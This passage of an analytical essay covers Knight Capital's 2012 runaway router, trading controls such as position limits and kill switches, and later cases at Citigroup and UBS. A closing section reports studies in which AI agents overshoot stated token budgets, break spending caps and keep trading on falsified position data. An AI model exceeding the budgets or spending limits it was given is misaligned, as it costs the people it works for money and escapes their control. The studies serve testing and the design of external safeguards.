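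Without a rule agreed beforehand, disconnecting must have looked like a drastic step. Knight handled about a tenth of US share trading, and INSEAD Knowledge notes that it was the designated market maker for more than 600 securities. An engineer who cut the firm off over a false alarm would have had to explain that to its customers and the exchange. But the cost of disconnecting was small compared with the risk. Knight's 2011 profit before tax was about $740,000 per trading day, while its trading loss on 1 August averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Ten days without any profit would therefore have cost less than one average minute of the failure. This comparison leaves out the customers that Knight might have lost, and nobody in the office could have known the final loss, although they could see a very large position that they could not explain.

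The SEC and the Journal also both give good evidence that staff were unsure of the source of the problem. This uncertainty explains why staff did not immediately stop the right program, but not why they left everything connected, since a firm can cut off all its trading without knowing which part is faulty. It also explains less of what they did later in the morning, because by the time they removed the new code they already suspected the router, SMARS, and they tried to repair it while it kept trading. The missing procedure explains this choice better than the uncertainty does.

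### Allspaw's criticism of the SEC order

In a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the SEC's order, published in Kitchen Soap, John Allspaw argues against reading the order as a post-mortem, the report engineers write after a failure to explain what happened and prevent a repeat. Most of the order lists what Knight did not do, but Allspaw wants to know why staff acted as they did. He also points out that the order lists only failures, so readers learn nothing about what staff got right during the diagnosis.

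The removal of the new code is his best example. He rightly suggests that it is unsurprising for engineers who see a problem just after installing new software to go back to the last version that worked. He goes too far in adding that the SEC implied otherwise, since it reported the effect of the removal without calling the decision unreasonable. But the SEC's order shows that the removal was a mistake without explaining why a competent engineer might have made it.

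Allspaw also objects to terms such as "appropriate" and "reasonably designed" because he thinks they depend on the outcome, so that Knight's controls would have counted as appropriate on 31 July and inappropriate a day later. His objection is fair for the vaguer findings, such as the one on inadequate guidance for staff. It does not apply to the finding that Knight had no automatic link between its capital limits and its orders, because an inspector could have established that on any day after the Market Access Rule took effect.

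Allspaw writes that no document can prescribe how to diagnose an incident, because people learn diagnosis through practice and have to improvise. He is probably right, but the SEC asked for guidance on when to disconnect. Such a rule is useful because staff can follow it without diagnosing the problem. It could be as simple as cutting off trading when an unexplained position passes a set size.

He skips the part of the order on capital thresholds, saying it had little value for explanation or prevention. But the SEC explained there why staff could not quickly trace the positions in the 33 Account, which is the closest the order comes to the kind of explanation he was looking for.

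Allspaw accepts that the SEC did its job as a regulator in the order, which was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules. The SEC had to establish whether Knight had adequate controls, not why each person acted as they did. Even to find that Knight broke the rules "willfully", it had to show only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that the firm knew it was breaking a rule. The order is therefore good evidence that Knight had no procedure for disconnecting SMARS, but poor evidence of how staff made their decisions that morning.

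He also wondered what had happened to the engineer who deployed the code. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, that engineer still worked at the merged company in 2016, but every manager above them, up to the chief technology officer, had resigned or been fired. No other published account confirms this.

### What Knight has not made public

Knight began an internal review within days, and in its 2013 settlement with the SEC it agreed to hire an independent consultant, whose review would cover its incident response. The SEC required the consultant to give the report to SEC staff and Knight, but did not require anyone to publish it. An investor lawsuit might have produced testimony from the people involved, but the parties settled it for $13 million before the court ruled on Knight's motion to dismiss, according to the law firm Saxena White's page *Knight Capital Group, Inc*.

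No full internal account appears to have come out since, and several of the questions in Kitchen Soap remain open. They include why the team removed the new code, whether they discussed it or one person acted alone, and whether managers outside the technology team gave directions. It is also unclear whether Knight or the exchange finally cut the connection. The most important missing detail is when the new code was removed. Without it, nobody outside Knight can tell how much of the 45 minutes staff spent finding the router and how long they left it connected after they suspected it.

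## Automatic limits on orders and positions

When SMARS began its unwanted trading on 1 August 2012, federal law already required Knight to have automatic limits that could have stopped it. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It covers every broker-dealer that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that trade with their own capital. Firms had to comply from 14 July 2011, although the SEC gave them until 30 November to meet certain requirements.

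### The Market Access Rule and Knight's violations

The rule contains no dollar figures, so each firm chooses its own limits. These must be "appropriate", and the firm's controls as a whole must be "reasonably designed". Two of the requirements apply directly to a runaway router. A firm must block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also block erroneous orders, including apparent duplicates and orders that exceed price or size limits, either individually or over a short period.

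Power Peg's child orders looked suspicious only when taken together. The rule mentioned short periods and duplicate orders, so it covered this kind of fault more than a year before it happened.

The SEC found that Knight had broken six parts of the rule.

| What the rule required | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed a capital threshold for the whole firm | No threshold had an automatic link to the sending of orders |
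| Block erroneous and duplicate orders | SMARS had no adequate check at the point where orders left for the market |
| Manage the other risks of market access | Knight lacked adequate procedures for installing code, for unused code and for responding to incidents |
| Keep a written description of the controls | The description was incomplete, and wrong in places, into the summer of 2012 |
| Review the controls at least once a year | The reviews did not adequately consider a malfunction in SMARS |
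| Have the chief executive certify compliance each year | The certificate referred only to "processes" |

The first two violations mattered most on the day, because either of the missing controls would have limited the loss, whatever had caused the orders. A correctly worded certificate would not have blocked any orders. The SEC similarly wrote that the lack of controls in SMARS made Knight's poor handling of old code "more consequential".

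Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC's press release called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had lost that much every 71 seconds, on average, during the incident. The settlement also covered the unmarked short sales and required Knight to adopt an independent consultant's recommendations or alternatives the consultant accepted. The consultant's review had to cover the automatic link between firm-wide capital thresholds and the sending of orders, a link Knight had lacked.

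### What each kind of limit measures

In October 2012 the Chicago Fed listed four controls that might have helped contain Knight's loss: a cap on the number of orders sent in a given period, a limit on the position a firm can take in one day, a limit on losses, and a kill switch. The SEC's order adds another control, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

| Control | What it measures | When it acts | What it can miss |
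|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of orders out with orders in | Shares sent against shares requested | Before the first excess order leaves | A mistake in the original request |
| Order-rate cap | Orders per second or minute | When the rate passes the cap | A slow error, or a few very large orders |
| Position limit | Value of the shares held, ideally with outstanding orders | Before or just after the position passes the limit | Repeated buying and reselling at a loss |
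| Loss limit | Money lost so far | After prices have moved against the firm | A loss that still looks like a profit |
| Kill switch | Nothing by itself | When a person or another limit triggers it | Anything its trigger misses |

Comparing each parent order with its child orders would have stopped the error earliest. If this check had counted the shares in child orders as they left the router, minus any that the exchanges reported as unfilled, it would have blocked the first excess order, and Knight would have acquired no extra shares. A cruder check that compared the total shares entering and leaving the router would also have worked quickly. If the 212 parent orders averaged 500 shares, customers had ordered 106,000 shares in all, and SMARS traded that many in under a second at its average rate.

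An order-rate cap is simpler because it only requires counting orders over time, but its usefulness depends on where the firm applies it. On an ordinary day, Knight made 4 million trades, or about 170 a second over the six and a half hours of regular trading. SMARS accounted for roughly a tenth of Knight's trading, so it normally averaged perhaps 17 trades a second. On 1 August it averaged about 1,480. A cap on the router at ten times its normal rate would have left room for busy periods and still caught the fault. A separate cap on each stock would probably have missed the fault in many of the 154 stocks, because they averaged fewer than ten trades a second each.

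The router also started slowly, so a cap of 170 trades a second might not have triggered in the first minute or two. These figures count trades, and a cap on orders would have triggered sooner if many child orders went unfilled.

A position limit measures risk more directly than an order-rate cap, which treats an order for 100 shares of a $5 stock the same as one for 100 shares of a $500 stock. The strictest position limits include outstanding orders, which Knight's own limits left out, and block an order before it can trade. A simpler version counts only completed trades and blocks the next order once the total is too high, but the position can still exceed the limit by the value of all the orders already on their way to the market.

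Position limits do not catch a program that loses money without accumulating shares. Nanex thought it saw a program in Exelon buying shares and immediately reselling them for 15 cents less, 40 times a second. At 100 shares per round trip, such a program would lose $36,000 a minute while its position kept returning to zero. A $1 million loss limit would stop it after about 28 minutes. But a loss limit might have acted late on positions like Knight's, because a program that pushes up the price of its own holdings can show a paper profit.

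A kill switch stops trading when a person or another control triggers it. Its designers have to decide whether it cuts off one program, one connection or the whole firm, and whether it also cancels orders already waiting at the exchanges. A manual switch would have helped Knight's staff that morning only once somebody chose to use it. For the switch to act fast enough, one of the other limits would have had to trigger it automatically.

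### The exchanges' formula

On 28 September 2012, executives of the main US stock exchanges, FINRA and a clearing organisation proposed such a trigger in a letter to the SEC. The letter, from the Industry Working Group (2012), calls the measure "peak net notional exposure". "Notional" here means the value of the shares. For each stock, the exchange subtracts the shares a firm has sold since the opening from those it has bought, multiplies the result by the price, and ignores the sign. It then adds up the results for all stocks:

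Exposure = the sum over all stocks of |*q* × *p*|

Here *q* is the number of shares bought minus the number sold, and *p* is the price. In the letter's example, a firm buys 100 shares of XYZ at $10 and sells 40, which leaves it $600 long. It sells short 100 shares of ABC at $5 and buys back 20, which leaves it $400 short. Its exposure is $600 + $400 = $1,000.

The word "net" is misleading, because purchases and sales offset each other only within the same stock. If they also offset each other across stocks, the example would give $200. The formula gives a gross position in the sense used so far, except that it starts from zero each morning, so it leaves out shares the firm already owned.

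Under the proposal, each broker would set its limits together with the exchange. The exchange would track the broker's exposure automatically and send alerts when the exposure reached agreed percentages of the limit. The broker could look into the cause and raise the limit if the trading was genuine. If the exposure reached the limit, the exchange would shut down the broker's trading session and reopen it only after an authorised person at the firm confirmed by voice. The working group wrote that preliminary data suggested this would have helped in "recent market events", but it did not publish the data.

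Allowing a broker to raise its own limit is sensible on a busy day, but it weakens the control during a fault. An employee who believes the orders are genuine, or who cannot tell, can raise the limit just before it would stop the trading. The proposal would be safer if whoever approved an increase had to explain the exposure first and worked outside the trading desk.

### What a $200 million limit would have done

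The working group proposed no figure for a firm of Knight's size, so this calculation assumes a limit of $200 million. Knight's unwanted position grew by an average of about $2.46 million a second and would have reached that limit after about 81 seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7% of its gross position. The same percentage loss on $200 million would have been about $14 million, or 3% of the actual loss. The same calculation gives the following results for other limits.

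| Limit | Time to reach it at the average rate | Loss at Knight's final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20 seconds | About $3.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | About $14 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | About $69 million |
| No limit (actual) | 45 minutes | $457.6 million |

The time estimate is less reliable than the loss estimate, because the position did not grow steadily. At a quarter of the average rate, the position would have taken about five and a half minutes to reach the $200 million limit. The loss would still have been about $14 million, because the position would have been the same size when trading stopped.

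The loss estimate assumes that the shut-off is instantaneous and that 7% is the right ratio for a smaller position. The ratio is probably too high, because Knight pushed prices further as it kept trading and had to sell what remained to Goldman Sachs quickly and at a discount. A firm with a $200 million position could have closed it more gradually. But a ten-second delay in the shut-off, at the average rate, would have added about $25 million to the position and $1.7 million to the loss.

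The calculation also assumes that Knight's ordinary business would not have used up the limit. Its long and short positions together typically came to about $4 billion in 2011, and $200 million is 5% of that. On a normal day, its market makers might have changed their holdings by more than 5% by midday. A firm-wide limit on the day's change in position might therefore have had to be $1 billion or more to avoid constant false alarms. A $200 million limit on SMARS alone is more realistic, because the router's job was to fill other people's orders and pass on the shares. Choosing a figure after the event also risks the hindsight that Allspaw warned about, but the result does not depend on choosing the right figure, since even a $1 billion limit would have prevented about 85% of the loss.

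The calculation also assumes that one limit covers all of Knight's trading, but each exchange could measure only the trades on its own market. If SMARS had divided its trades equally among four exchanges, each with a $200 million limit, the position could have reached $800 million, and the loss about $55 million, before all four cut Knight off. Separate measurement can also cause false alarms. If a firm buys 1,000 shares on one exchange and sells 1,000 shares of the same stock on another, it has no net position, but each exchange records one.

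The working group therefore suggested studying a longer-term control at the clearing agencies of DTCC, which settle trades from all the exchanges. DTCC could not have run such a control well in 2012, because some firms held back their trade data until late in the day to offset purchases against sales before submitting it. DTCC's clearing agency for shares had asked the SEC in 2006 to approve a rule requiring near-immediate submission, and the proposal was still under review six years later. The Chicago Fed found similar gaps elsewhere, because many trading firms used several clearing brokers, exchanges and clearinghouses, and none of these could see a firm's whole position.

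The trading firm is best placed to add up all its trades. The working group recommended that firms use "drop copies", duplicate reports of completed trades that an exchange sends over a separate connection. These let a firm measure its position even when its main trading system is faulty. Knight's 33 Account already held a nearly complete record of its unwanted trades, but the account was not linked to the router.

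### Delay, wrongful halts and checks inside the software

Each pre-trade check takes time, and some firms make money by reaching an exchange before their competitors. The Chicago Fed wrote that some brokers advertised how quickly they could check a customer's order, which gives them a reason to check less. The delay was a real disadvantage for the firms it interviewed, but there are two ways to reduce it.

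If an exchange runs the checks itself, all its members face the same delay, so none gains an advantage by skipping a check. But the exchange still has to compete with faster exchanges, and the Chicago Fed left open whether high-speed firms that owned stakes in exchanges influenced how those exchanges designed their controls. A firm can also run a slower check alongside its trading system, which lets each order leave without waiting and blocks later orders if the total becomes too large. This allows some overshoot, but even ten seconds of it on 1 August would have cost Knight far less than having no automatic stop.

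Wrongful halts are a more serious problem. A market maker that has just bought shares may need to sell them within seconds, and a limit that blocks all its orders can leave it holding them. A halt in a volatile market would also remove a firm that other investors rely on to trade with.

On 2 October 2012 the SEC held a round table on trading technology. According to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the US securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, everyone on the panel about responding to malfunctions supported kill switches but disagreed on the design. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair, asked whether an elaborate switch would add complexity and whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better. The panellists valued simplicity, but they wanted several layers and thresholds to prevent a halt at the wrong moment, and time for the firm to explain itself before the switch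 operated. Anna Ewing, Nasdaq's chief information officer, warned against treating a kill switch as a "big red easy button", according to MacSweeney's *It's Time to Get Serious About Software Testing, Says SEC Roundtable*.

A position limit can give warnings, but the final stop has to operate without waiting for an explanation. With a $200 million limit and alerts at 50% and 80%, Knight would have received the first alert about 41 seconds before the cut-off and the second about 16 seconds before it. That is enough time to display an alert on an engineer's screen, but not to hold a telephone call. If the exchange had waited five minutes for an explanation, the position would have grown by about another $740 million, at a cost of roughly $50 million.

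A firm has better ways to make a wrongful halt less harmful. It can apply the limit to one router, as Knight could have done with SMARS, and keep the rest of its business running. It can also block orders that increase a position while still allowing those that reduce it, so that a market maker can close its positions. This would also have stopped Power Peg, which kept adding to the same positions, provided that the check used a correct record of what Knight held. However, these refinements require more code, and Schapiro's worry about complexity applies to them too.

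The round table also discussed testing as a way to prevent such errors. Panellists on software quality preferred a firm's own testers to outside ones, who would need a long time to learn the business, and recommended that colleagues review each other's code throughout development. But they accepted that nobody can be certain how much testing is enough. The working group likewise concluded in its letter that testing cannot find every error and that firms need other safeguards.

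Varma objected on jrvarma.in to repeating earlier checks inside SMARS, but he accepted one kind of internal check, the assertion, which is a line of code that stops a program if its data make no sense. His examples of such data are a negative price or quantity and an order dated in the future.

An assertion would have been enough to stop Power Peg. A total of 600 shares sent for a 500-share order makes as little sense as a negative quantity, and a program can test for it in one line. The test does not verify that the customer had permission to place the order, so it does not repeat the earlier checks. Varma was "in complete agreement" with the SEC's finding on code deployment, unused code and incident response.

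The assertion would need a reliable count, so it belongs where orders leave SMARS rather than inside Power Peg. This is a good reason for the SEC's emphasis on the point just before orders reach the market.

### Kill switches and the European rules

Markets Media reported that by late September 2012 the four largest US exchange operators (NYSE Euronext, Nasdaq, Bats and Direct Edge) had said they were prepared to set up kill switches that would trigger when a member's trading exceeded a specified limit. In December, Flanagan (2012) wrote that exchanges in the US and Europe were beginning to put such systems in place, and suggested that the US exchanges may have moved first to avoid stricter legislation.

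The European Union wrote more detailed requirements into law. Since January 2018, MiFID II and its technical standards have required firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. After a set number of repeated automatic executions, a firm's trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This limit on repetition would have applied directly to Power Peg, because it works without a correct fill count or information about the firm's capital.

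It is hard to judge how well these limits have worked, because firms have little reason to announce the mistaken orders they block, while regulators publish the cases in which a control failed. The published cases show how controls fail, but not how often. Citigroup's 2022 error in London is more informative than most because the regulators also described the controls that worked.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

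On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed the value into the field for the number of units. The system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

The order then went through a series of controls. A trader could override some of them (soft blocks) but not others (hard blocks).

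| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Two hard blocks in the order entry system | Stopped $248 billion |
| Soft blocks in the same system | The trader overrode them all |
| Final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Controls in the electronic trading system, before execution | Blocked seven more orders, leaving $189 billion |
| Four controls during execution | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
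| The trader's cancellation at 9:10, 14 minutes after the order | Ended the selling after $1.4 billion of trades |

Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss. The automatic controls made a large difference, since only 0.3% of the basket was sold. The selling still averaged $100 million a minute, about two-thirds of the rate at which Knight's position had grown, and one index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

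The algorithm Citigroup chose also helped, because it was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. If it had sent all the orders to the market at once, the trader's cancellation after 14 minutes would have come much too late.

The soft blocks failed because the system combined 711 warnings in one pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss them without scrolling down. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* states that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest soft. A trader who often sees long lists of harmless warnings will probably learn to click through them, much as the recipients of Knight's "Power Peg disabled" e-mails generally did not review such messages.

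The most important control missing from Citigroup's London desk was a hard block on the total value of a basket, which the equivalent desk in New York had had since 2013. London had a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock in the basket, but the FCA considered this too high to be effective. A block at $1 billion on the whole basket would have stopped the order before any shares were sold, and would have been well above the desk's normal baskets if those were around $58 million. Citigroup had also raised a limit on live orders when markets were volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, and had not since checked whether the new level was still effective.

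Human monitoring added almost no protection. One team passed on none of the 284 alerts that the trade generated. Another team's monitoring system filtered out all but eight, and that team sent its first e-mail about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million.

A check comparing orders sent with orders received would have triggered first at Knight, but it would not have helped Citigroup, whose algorithm was correctly carrying out a wrong instruction. A limit on total value would have caught both errors, because it does not depend on where the error began.

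### The US rule in 2025 and 2026

The Market Access Rule remains in force, and recent cases mostly involve firms that set their limits too high or applied them to too few orders. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) criticises firms for setting thresholds that do not suit their business, raising them temporarily without approval, failing to consider separate control systems together, and excluding certain types of order from price checks. Knight had a similar gap in 2012, when its 9.5% price cap did not apply to orders for the opening auction.

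The trading platform operator Liquidnet had a default credit threshold of $1 billion for its customers, according to Markets Media's *SEC Charges Liquidnet With Violations of Market Access Rule*. Liquidnet paid $5 million to settle this and other charges, including poor protection of its subscribers' trading information (SEC, *In the Matter of Liquidnet, Inc*, January 2025). A customer with a faulty program could build up a position many times its own capital without reaching a limit that high.

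In 2026 the exchange Nasdaq Texas took action against TD Securities (USA). FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the firm and its predecessor, Cowen, had set a control on order volume too high from at least November 2021 to April 2026. According to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, Cowen had not applied its price check to orders that clients amended electronically, and the firm had no system for documenting and reviewing traders' decisions to override soft blocks. The lack of such a system is more worrying than the gap in the price check, because without records of overrides a firm cannot tell whether its staff are investigating warnings or dismissing them.

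An error at UBS in March 2025 resembles Knight's more closely. Cboe's *Letter of Consent* describes a customer's order to buy 100,000 warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. The lowest offer was $0.041 per warrant, so the order should have cost about $4,100. It was large for such a thinly traded security, and a soft block correctly paused it. UBS staff reviewed and released it. UBS had designed its system so that orders released this way skipped the later checks in its router.

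The system then divided the order into child orders and gave each one a limit price based on the best market prices at that moment. Each child order helped push up the offer price, so the next received a higher limit. Some trades were at more than $4,500 per warrant. At the highest price that Cboe recorded, 100 warrants would have cost over $458,000.

A limit that moves with the price gives little protection against a program that is moving the price. Suppose the system allows each child order to pay up to 10% more than the latest price. Every order passes the test, but after 122 increases of 10% the price has risen more than 100,000-fold, from $0.041 to over $4,500. The fault differs from Knight's because the UBS system did not buy more warrants than the customer wanted, but both systems checked each child order without measuring the combined effect of the orders already sent.

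The exchanges cancelled all trades in the warrant at $0.04 or more between 3:47 p.m. and 3:51 p.m. UBS settled in August 2026, according to Cboe's list of disciplinary actions, without admitting or denying the violations. It paid $15,000 to each of two Cboe exchanges.

UBS already had a suitable check for most shares, those subject to the limit up-limit down system. Its software stopped sending child orders once their prices reached a set distance from the price at the time the parent order arrived. Warrants are outside that system, so the check did not apply to them. Staff could have entered a maximum price by hand before releasing the order, but UBS did not require them to. FINRA recommends using the price at the time of the first child order as a benchmark for monitoring the combined effect of the later ones, and applying controls to all orders in all trading sessions.

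## What the case implies for AI systems that can spend or trade

Power Peg did enormous damage with very little information because each of its orders could commit Knight's money and nothing automatically limited the total. A system is therefore not safe merely because its knowledge is narrow.

This matters for AI agents, programs in which a language model (the technology behind chatbots) repeatedly chooses an action and carries it out through other software. Some agents already handle money. The retail broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

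### What a system knows and what it may do

One way to make an AI system safer is to restrict what it knows. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) accepted that this can work but argued that developers can also restrict the system's task and leave its knowledge unrestricted. For example, a machine translation system needs to know about sport, chemistry, history and human motives to translate any text well, and developers train it on text of every kind. But it only takes in one piece of text and returns another. More knowledge improves the translation without expanding the system's task.

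Drexler left open how many tasks are like this. He also warned that similar understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it for "unconstrained profit maximization".

His argument covers systems with broad knowledge, and Knight's router adds the case of a system with hardly any.

| | Authority limited in practice | Authority with no effective limit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow knowledge | RLP code on the seven updated servers | Power Peg |
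| Broad knowledge | Drexler's translation system | Drexler's profit-maximising corporation |

In both rows, the danger is in the right-hand column. Knight's software failure shows that a system can do great harm without understanding much, though a single case cannot establish a general law.

Drexler also wrote that developers conventionally bound an objective by its purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side effects. Power Peg's purpose and scope were narrow. On 1 August its task was to fill customers' orders, and it could only send more orders for the same stock in the same direction. But nobody had limited how much money or how many shares it could use. People who call a system "narrow" usually mean that its purpose is narrow, which does not limit how much it can spend.

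A limit on Power Peg's resources would have needed only a running total and a fixed maximum. It would not have needed to predict prices or recognise a fault. Choosing the maximum takes some knowledge of the business, but people can set it in advance.

The case also shows a risk in one of Drexler's proposals. He suggested controlling AI systems at their boundaries, partly by withholding information, because a system cannot perform a task without the information it requires. But stopping on time also requires information, which Power Peg lacked. Before developers withhold information from a system, they need to check that none of its limits depends on that information.

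Drexler also expected competition to help, since developers who optimise a system will tend to remove activities that use resources without serving its purpose. Power Peg's excess trading fit that description, but it cost Knight nothing until the function ran again in 2012. Knight is not a direct counterexample, because Drexler was writing about systems that developers train and optimise, but even in those systems optimisation can remove only the waste that somebody measures.

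### A count inside the system or a limit outside it

Knight could have stopped the router with a working count inside Power Peg or with a limit enforced by separate software. The best argument for the internal count is that it stops each job before any unwanted stock builds up. A system that tracks its commitments can also detect when a job is finished and plan how to use the rest of its budget.

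An external limit usually checks only the total, so it treats a large position that the firm wants the same as an equally large mistake. At Knight, a firm-wide limit loose enough for normal business would still have allowed an expensive error.

The external limit still works when the internal count is wrong or, as at Knight, disconnected. It also covers faults that nobody has thought of.

External limits can fail too. Knight's $2 million limit on the 33 Account had no link to the router. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that gives AI agents budgets for tool calls, US dollars and tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). A run is supposed to stop when any budget reaches zero, but version 0.0.3 did not stop a run when its dollar budget ran out. It also accepted negative amounts when one agent passed part of its budget to another, so an agent with $100 could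 hand over −$50 and end up with $150. The developers fixed both faults in the next version.

Even the corrected version depends on the application to report dollar costs, because the budgeting software has no price data for the models. If the application does not report them, the dollar budget stays full, just as Power Peg's count stayed at zero. A firm should therefore test an external limit by deliberately exceeding it in a trial, as well as check that it exists.

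When one agent delegates work to another, *Concordat* sensibly has the software subtract the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget. A router that counted shares as it sent them would apply the same rule to child orders.

A firm that lets an AI agent commit its money therefore needs both controls, and they must not rely on the same count.

### Whether AI agents keep to a budget

If language models reliably kept to the budgets in their instructions, external limits would matter less. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, in 5,835 runs with two openly available models. The agents had to repair faulty programs, and after each attempt they learned how many hidden tests the program had passed. In the main experiment, the larger model worked on each of 136 tasks four times under each of five conditions, with a budget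 of 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced but not mentioned | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, with an unrelated sentence in the instructions | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Agents that were only told the budget used six times as much on average, just 8% less than agents with no budget at all. Usage varied widely between runs. In 121 of the 544 runs with a stated budget, the agent continued until it reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, so the stated budget failed in the runs that most needed a limit. These runs must account for most of the total usage, and many of the others may have stayed within budget only because the agent solved the task quickly.

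Enforcing the budget worked, but it reduced the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points because it also ended runs that would have succeeded later. Telling the agent about the enforced budget did not help. Agents with that information solved 2.8 percentage points fewer tasks than agents whose instructions contained an unrelated sentence of the same length, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the agent its remaining budget at every turn made no large difference either.

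Both models are much weaker than the leading commercial ones, and tokens measure the agent's computing work, not money spent. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed both limitations. It tested five stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, in four settings. In one, the agent managed a warehouse for 24 simulated weeks with budgets for dollars, time and storage space.

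Lin and colleagues recorded each run without a budget limit. They then replayed it to the same model turn by turn, told it the amount used so far, and asked how much more the task would need or whether it had become impossible. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. In every combination of model and setting, they underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it.

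In the warehouse, each model's estimated range for its remaining needs contained the true figure between 17% and 50% of the time, depending on the model. For dollar costs, simple arithmetic often did about as well as the models. An agent that has spent $30,000 in three of 12 turns will spend another $90,000 if it continues at the same rate, and software can calculate that without a language model.

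The models' judgement was still useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The rule would have stopped only 37% to 58% of the failed runs, so it could reduce waste but not guarantee a maximum on token use. The researchers gave the models the correct total each time, so the experiment tested forecasting rather than counting.

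Shopping agents followed a spending cap more reliably than an approximate budget. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 tasks. When the customer set a cap, 85% of answers stayed within it, but only 49% fell within the intended range when the customer asked for a basket costing "around" a certain amount, often because the agent spent too little. About one answer in seven broke the cap, which may be good enough for suggestions that a customer reviews but is poor for automatic payments.

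Developers can use ordinary code to count what an agent has used, so the agent does not have to remember it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a Budget Tracker that shows the agent at every step how much of each tool's allowance it has used and how much is left. This is meant to let the model adapt its plans without further training. It may help more in a long task with many tool calls than in the program repairs, where a budget for two attempts left little to plan.

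### Trading agents with wrong position data

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to Knight's failure. The researchers gave trading agents $5,000 each and replayed a month of US share prices for about 100 large companies. An adaptive agent chose its own tools and next steps, while a procedural agent went through fixed stages of analysis, decision and trading. The researchers falsified the holdings that each agent saw for selected stocks and kept a correct record separately.

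| | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported holding | Always zero | Always the same positive amount |
| What the agent did | Kept buying | Kept selling, and built up a short position |
| Return with correct data | +7.8% | +0.9% |
| Return with false data | +9.8% | −61% |
| Largest fall from a peak, with false data | 3.1% | 92% |

The adaptive agent made almost the same error as Power Peg. Its purchases succeeded, but its reported holding stayed at zero, so it bought again. It made money only because the price rose that month, so a limit on losses would not have stopped it, though a limit on position size could have.

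The procedural agent's $5,000 shrank to $1,928.82. Available cash may explain much of the difference between the two agents. The adaptive agent had about 88% of its capital invested on average, so its cash was probably an external limit on its buying. The procedural agent could sell short, and its positions averaged more than six times its capital. Short sales bring in cash, so its reported cash balance rose while it was losing money.

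Yan and colleagues deliberately gave the agents false position data, so their experiment shows what an agent may do when its record of its position is wrong, but not how often such errors occur. They also ignored trading fees and the effect of the agents' orders on prices, and that price effect was a large part of Knight's loss.

In another of their tests, an agent lost track of its position even though the researchers had falsified only prices and news. It bought nine Apple shares during a fake crash and sold them the next day. On the third day it did nothing, because it wrongly treated the shares as still in its account. This is only one episode, but it suggests that a correct trading record is not enough if the agent relies on its own memory.

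Ordinary programming mistakes can also corrupt the record. *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent in actual use and lists the faults its developers corrected. In one, the function that recorded completed trades silently corrupted the average purchase price of a holding. In another, the software reported a failed trade as "queued", so anyone relying on that status would have expected the trade to go through. Reviewers found both faults through adversarial review, in which they try to make the software fail.

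### Limits outside trading agents

Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven designs have published code, and none of it enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic exit after a set loss) outside the model. The published code also can't send real orders, so anyone who uses it to trade has to add that code and could add limits at the same time, though the published designs include no reminder to do so.

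The researchers also simulated a market with hundreds of agents, based on how three language models had traded in tests. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run because the agents all sold their entire positions at almost the same time. The simulated version of the exchanges' trading pause did not start in any of 300 runs. Automatic halts and firm loss limits outside the models prevented the crashes, and did so across 15 variations of the simulation. The number of agents that would cause a crash in a real market could be very different.

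Power Peg's small, ordinary-looking orders showed that a limit on each order would not be enough. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) makes the same point about agents and proposes a limit on their total actions over a period. It also proposes adding up the actions of different agents built on the same model, because one faulty update could affect them all.

The same paper proposes a kill switch that operates when the model's confidence falls too low. This would be a weak safeguard on its own against a failure like Knight's, because an agent with false position data may assign high confidence to every trade. The ceiling therefore has to work regardless of the model's confidence.

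### What financial regulators require

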